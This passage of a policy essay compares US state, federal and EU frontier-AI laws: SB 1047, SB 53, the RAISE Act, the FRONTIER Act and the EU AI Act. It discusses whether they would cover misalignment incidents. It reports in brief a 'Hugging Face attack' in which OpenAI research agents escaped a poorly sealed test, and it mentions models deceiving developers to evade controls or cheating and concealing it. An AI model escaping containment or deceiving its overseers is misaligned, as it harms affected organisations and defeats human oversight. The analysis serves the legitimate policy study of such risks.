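Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. In its final form, it placed these duties on their developers:

- Before training, write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure that it could be fully shut down.
- Before using or releasing the model, assess whether it could cause "critical harm", broadly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
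- Keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
- Hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill did not require developers to get a licence. A developer would decide for itself whether the risk was reasonable, and the attorney general could later argue in court that it had decided wrongly. If a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

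Opponents predicted that California would lose open models, whose weights anyone can download. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would hold developers responsible for other people's misuse, and that its shutdown requirement would make programmers reluctant to build on open models. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Start-up investors thought the legal risk would entrench large companies, which could bear it most easily.

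Wiener replied that the shutdown duty applied only to copies that a developer still controlled. He also pointed out that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its head office to Texas, and that start-ups would rarely spend $100 million on a model. His answers about departures and small firms were good, but his answer on open models was incomplete, because a developer could still be sued over a downloaded copy that somebody else had cheaply modified. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and Anthropic, after winning several amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

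The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, similarly says that Newsom thought the bill was too broadly written and not properly based on risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the industry's objections.

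The Hugging Face attack seriously weakened Newsom's second reason as it applies to alignment. No customer was using the research model behind most of the attack. The danger came from what the model could do and how OpenAI tested it, and a rule based on where people use AI would not have covered either.

### The laws in force

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-led the group. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, along those lines. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

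New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became milder in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
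|---|---|---|---|
| **When it applies** | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| **Which models** | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Strictest duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations |
| **Main duty** | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test the model, and assess and reduce serious risks |
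| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California requires a framework only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, the framework must explain which capabilities the company considers catastrophic, how it reduces the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages models that only its own staff use. Every three months, the company must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026)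 adds that the law forbids companies from punishing employees who disclose such risks and lets those employees sue.

SB 53 makes companies' voluntary safety frameworks a legal obligation, but the companies still write them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do. A company can also change its commitments if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, and no official has the power to refuse the change. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause.

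Illinois passed a third state law on frontier AI, SB 315, in 2026. Like the other two, it centers on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it is the only one of the three that requires third-party audits. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own safety framework, which no one could tell from reading the published framework alone.

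California dropped compulsory audits when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, but in September 2026 it passed two laws that regulate auditors. From 2029, auditors must register with the state, and they may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same work at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that developers still do not have to hire an auditor, though an audit may reduce their liability. Newsom soon ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

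The European Commission has much stronger powers than any of the states. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. An official code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it assess several risks, including loss of control, decide whether each is acceptable under criteria they choose, and send a report to the Commission's AI Office. But the Act mostly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's research model.

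### Enforcement after the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face is the most serious known case of misalignment, yet it may not have been reportable under California's SB 53, the first American law written for such cases. SB 53 requires a report when a loss of control causes death or injury, or when harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Nobody was hurt in the attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if that behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and the developer was not deliberately testing for it. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that escaped a badly sealed test meet that description.

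The deadline is uncertain too. A company has 15 days from discovering an incident, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and early July but connected the attack to their own agents only on 20 July, so lawyers could argue that the 15 days began at any of those points.

The most important case against a frontier developer has relied at least partly on older law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack and by the end of September had served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and violating a law against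 unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Before the suit, OpenAI told CBS News that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organisations since the incident (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

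The suit offers some encouragement to Thierer and others who would rely on existing law, because California used general rules on nuisance and fraud to sue over an internal test that an AI law might have missed. But it sued four months after the attack, and the court has yet to decide whether those rules apply. AI laws and general laws can also work together. The state accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), and a law that makes companies publish detailed safety claims gives prosecutors more to compare with the companies' conduct.

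An earlier complaint did concern SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Stelling and colleagues had found vague wording throughout the industry's frameworks, and such wording protects a company when a law adopts the company's own text as the standard.

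The fines are also small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that must publish a framework in California. In Europe, by contrast, a company with worldwide sales of $20 billion could owe $600 million. A fine deters a developer only if it exceeds the gain from hurrying, and $1 million is probably less than the value of releasing a leading model a month early. The threat of publicity or a lawsuit may matter more.

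### The predictions compared with the record

SB 1047 never took effect, so the warnings about it were never tested. SB 53 lacks the provisions that caused most of the alarm: the shutdown requirement, the duty to withhold a dangerous model and the yearly audit. If developers keep releasing open models under SB 53, that would therefore not refute Li's warning about SB 1047.

AI companies have not deserted California. The *Los Angeles Times* cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, far more than all the other states together, and that this money had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. OpenAI still has its headquarters in San Francisco. This counts against a prediction that any frontier AI law would drive AI companies out of the state. But half of the money is linked to two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors might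 have put in more without the law. The figures also cannot show whether a founder who would have started a company in California chose Texas instead.

SB 53 is unlikely to have caused this concentration, though it may look like the entrenchment that critics predicted. The cost of training had limited the number of frontier developers long before the law, and the law's heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which if anything gives smaller rivals a slight advantage. Brookings suggests that start-ups may adopt the same practices anyway because investors and customers come to expect them. In that case, the law would also raise costs for companies exempt from those duties.

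Compliance costs are the least documented part of the record. *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns of heavy burdens and of reports that could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. SB 53 lets companies redact such secrets and weaknesses but does not require them to disclose what they spend on compliance, so outsiders cannot check the warning about burdens against public figures. A useful estimate would separate the work added by the law from safety work that companies had already promised to do.

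The public also doesn't know how many incidents have been reported to California, because the reports are confidential and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish an anonymised summary until 2027. Even then, a low number could mean that little went wrong, that companies failed to report, or that the definition of an incident excluded most of what happened. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener himself said it was too early to judge the law.

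The models that companies held back in 2026 are also poor evidence about these laws. Anthropic suspended two models because of federal export controls, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images. It blamed unpredictable regulation, but its main complaint concerned data protection rather than the AI Act. By December 2026 the Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, too short a time for a contested case to finish.

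### Pre-emption, and who should make the rules

Federal law can displace state law on the same matter, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The order also called on Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

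The Commerce Department was to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with such laws. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and SB 53 remained in force. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to tell states not to pass rules while passing none of its own.

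Libertarians argue for a single rule partly because a model trained in California is sold everywhere, so one large state can in effect regulate companies and customers who have no vote there. Dozens of laws with different definitions would also create legal costs that large companies can absorb and small ones cannot, a barrier to entry of the kind Stigler described. Thierer has argued for a "learning period" in which governments hold off on new AI rules while people find out what the technology does.

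Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, made the industry's version of this argument at a debate in December 2026, saying that some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. His example, reported in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, was that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do it. That conflict is real, but it comes from consumer law. The frontier laws of California and New York are close copies of each other, so a company that complies with one has done much of the work of complying with the other.

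Federalists can draw on Hayek too. If nobody knows which rules work, several states trying different ones will learn more than a single legislature, and a mistake in one state will do less damage than a national mistake. A company can also leave a badly governed state more easily than a badly governed country. At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy". He objected to freezing their laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also uses the phrase "laboratories of democracy" when it compares state laws with European ones.

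This reply is weaker for frontier AI than for most subjects. A state's experiment is useful when its effects stay within that state, but the effects of a catastrophe would spread beyond it. Fiefia accepts this, and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government while keeping matters such as fraud and children's safety for the states. His remaining objection is that states should be able to act until Congress does. His own bill would require AI companies in Utah to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

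A federal rule can be a ceiling, which forbids states to demand more, or a floor, which lets them go further. A ceiling gives companies a single rule but locks in Congress's mistakes. Under a floor, companies may still face several rules. A libertarian who wants uniformity mainly to keep regulation light has no reason to accept a floor, but one who is more afraid of companies capturing a federal agency than of a patchwork of state laws might prefer it.

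### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft from June that would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI for three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below:

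| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pass a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Give a licensed outside body continuing access to assess whether safeguards are adequate |

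Each violation could cost $1 million a day. The bill also defines reportable incidents more broadly than SB 53 does, since the summary lists loss of control without requiring that anyone be hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable under it.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. These limits partly address Patel's fear of vague powers, but they would not have protected Anthropic from the Pentagon, which did not claim that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe.

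The official in charge could raise the bill's thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If training methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, two years after the law passed a developer could use about a ninth of the computation to match the abilities of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and the law would not cover the new model.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and the summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. On 19 November Trahan released revisions that would instead keep state laws that protect people more and displace only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revisions would also let the government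 order a developer to fix a problem without waiting for an emergency. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that developers would have to disclose and audit their use of AI to build more AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published the new bill's text.

On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a bill with compulsory frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It too would set minimum standards, which Maloy says would leave Utah room to set its own safeguards.

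Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give the government less discretion. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws on the same subjects. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should remain free to go further in most areas, so the company may have changed its position on overriding state laws.

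Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, and their majorities take office in January 2027. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate on most bills. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House, so even if all Democrats voted together, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that a strong AI bill might get the 60 votes but that Congress would struggle to override a veto. He thinks narrower measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, have better prospects.

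### Whether any law requires alignment

A law can help alignment by funding research, requiring companies to take part in it, or holding back dangerous systems while it continues. Legislators have done the least to fund research. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers could use. The June draft in Congress would have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, which is about ten times its predecessor's 2024 budget each year. Neither the cluster nor the money would be reserved for alignment.

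Nearly all the laws in force rely on the second method, in a weak form. California and New York require companies to write down how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades control. Illinois does the same and also requires an auditor. These laws set no minimum for alignment research, so a company whose written framework promised very little could comply while spending very little on it.

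The European Commission's power to restrict a model is the clearest example of the third method already in force. Several American bills would add something similar, but they often aim at other dangers:

- The American AI Security Act would make developers give the National Security Agency up to 60 days to review a model before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says that the reviews would look for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
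- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, yet it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would not have applied to that attack.
- A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. It would hold back the systems that worry MIRI most, but only in the United States.

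None of the laws in force in California, New York or the EU requires a developer to show that a model is aligned, nor would SB 1047 have done so. The closest proposal is a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal that would require companies to demonstrate, in isolated government facilities, that high-risk systems are safe. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that she has not introduced it as a bill. There is no way to verify alignment, so officials who applied such a requirement strictly would in effect impose a ban.

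Under the FRONTIER Act, outside assessors would answer an easier question, whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. In an invented example, a model has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage and would bring $15 billion in benefits. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass, even if the people harmed received none of the benefits. An assessor who put the chance at 2 per cent would fail it. When the risk comes from misalignment, no assessor has a reliable way to choose between those two estimates.

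Because these tests depend on the scale of possible harm, they can miss the evidence that alignment researchers most need. A model that regularly cheats and conceals it, but has done little damage so far, may never trigger a report. The disclosures that Kokotajlo proposes about the goals of internal systems would cover such a model. The European code comes closest to requiring them. Its signatories tell the AI Office which principles a model should follow and how to rank them when they conflict. Officials can then test the model against those principles, but the company does not have to publish them, and the disclosures cover only models that it intends to sell or release in Europe.
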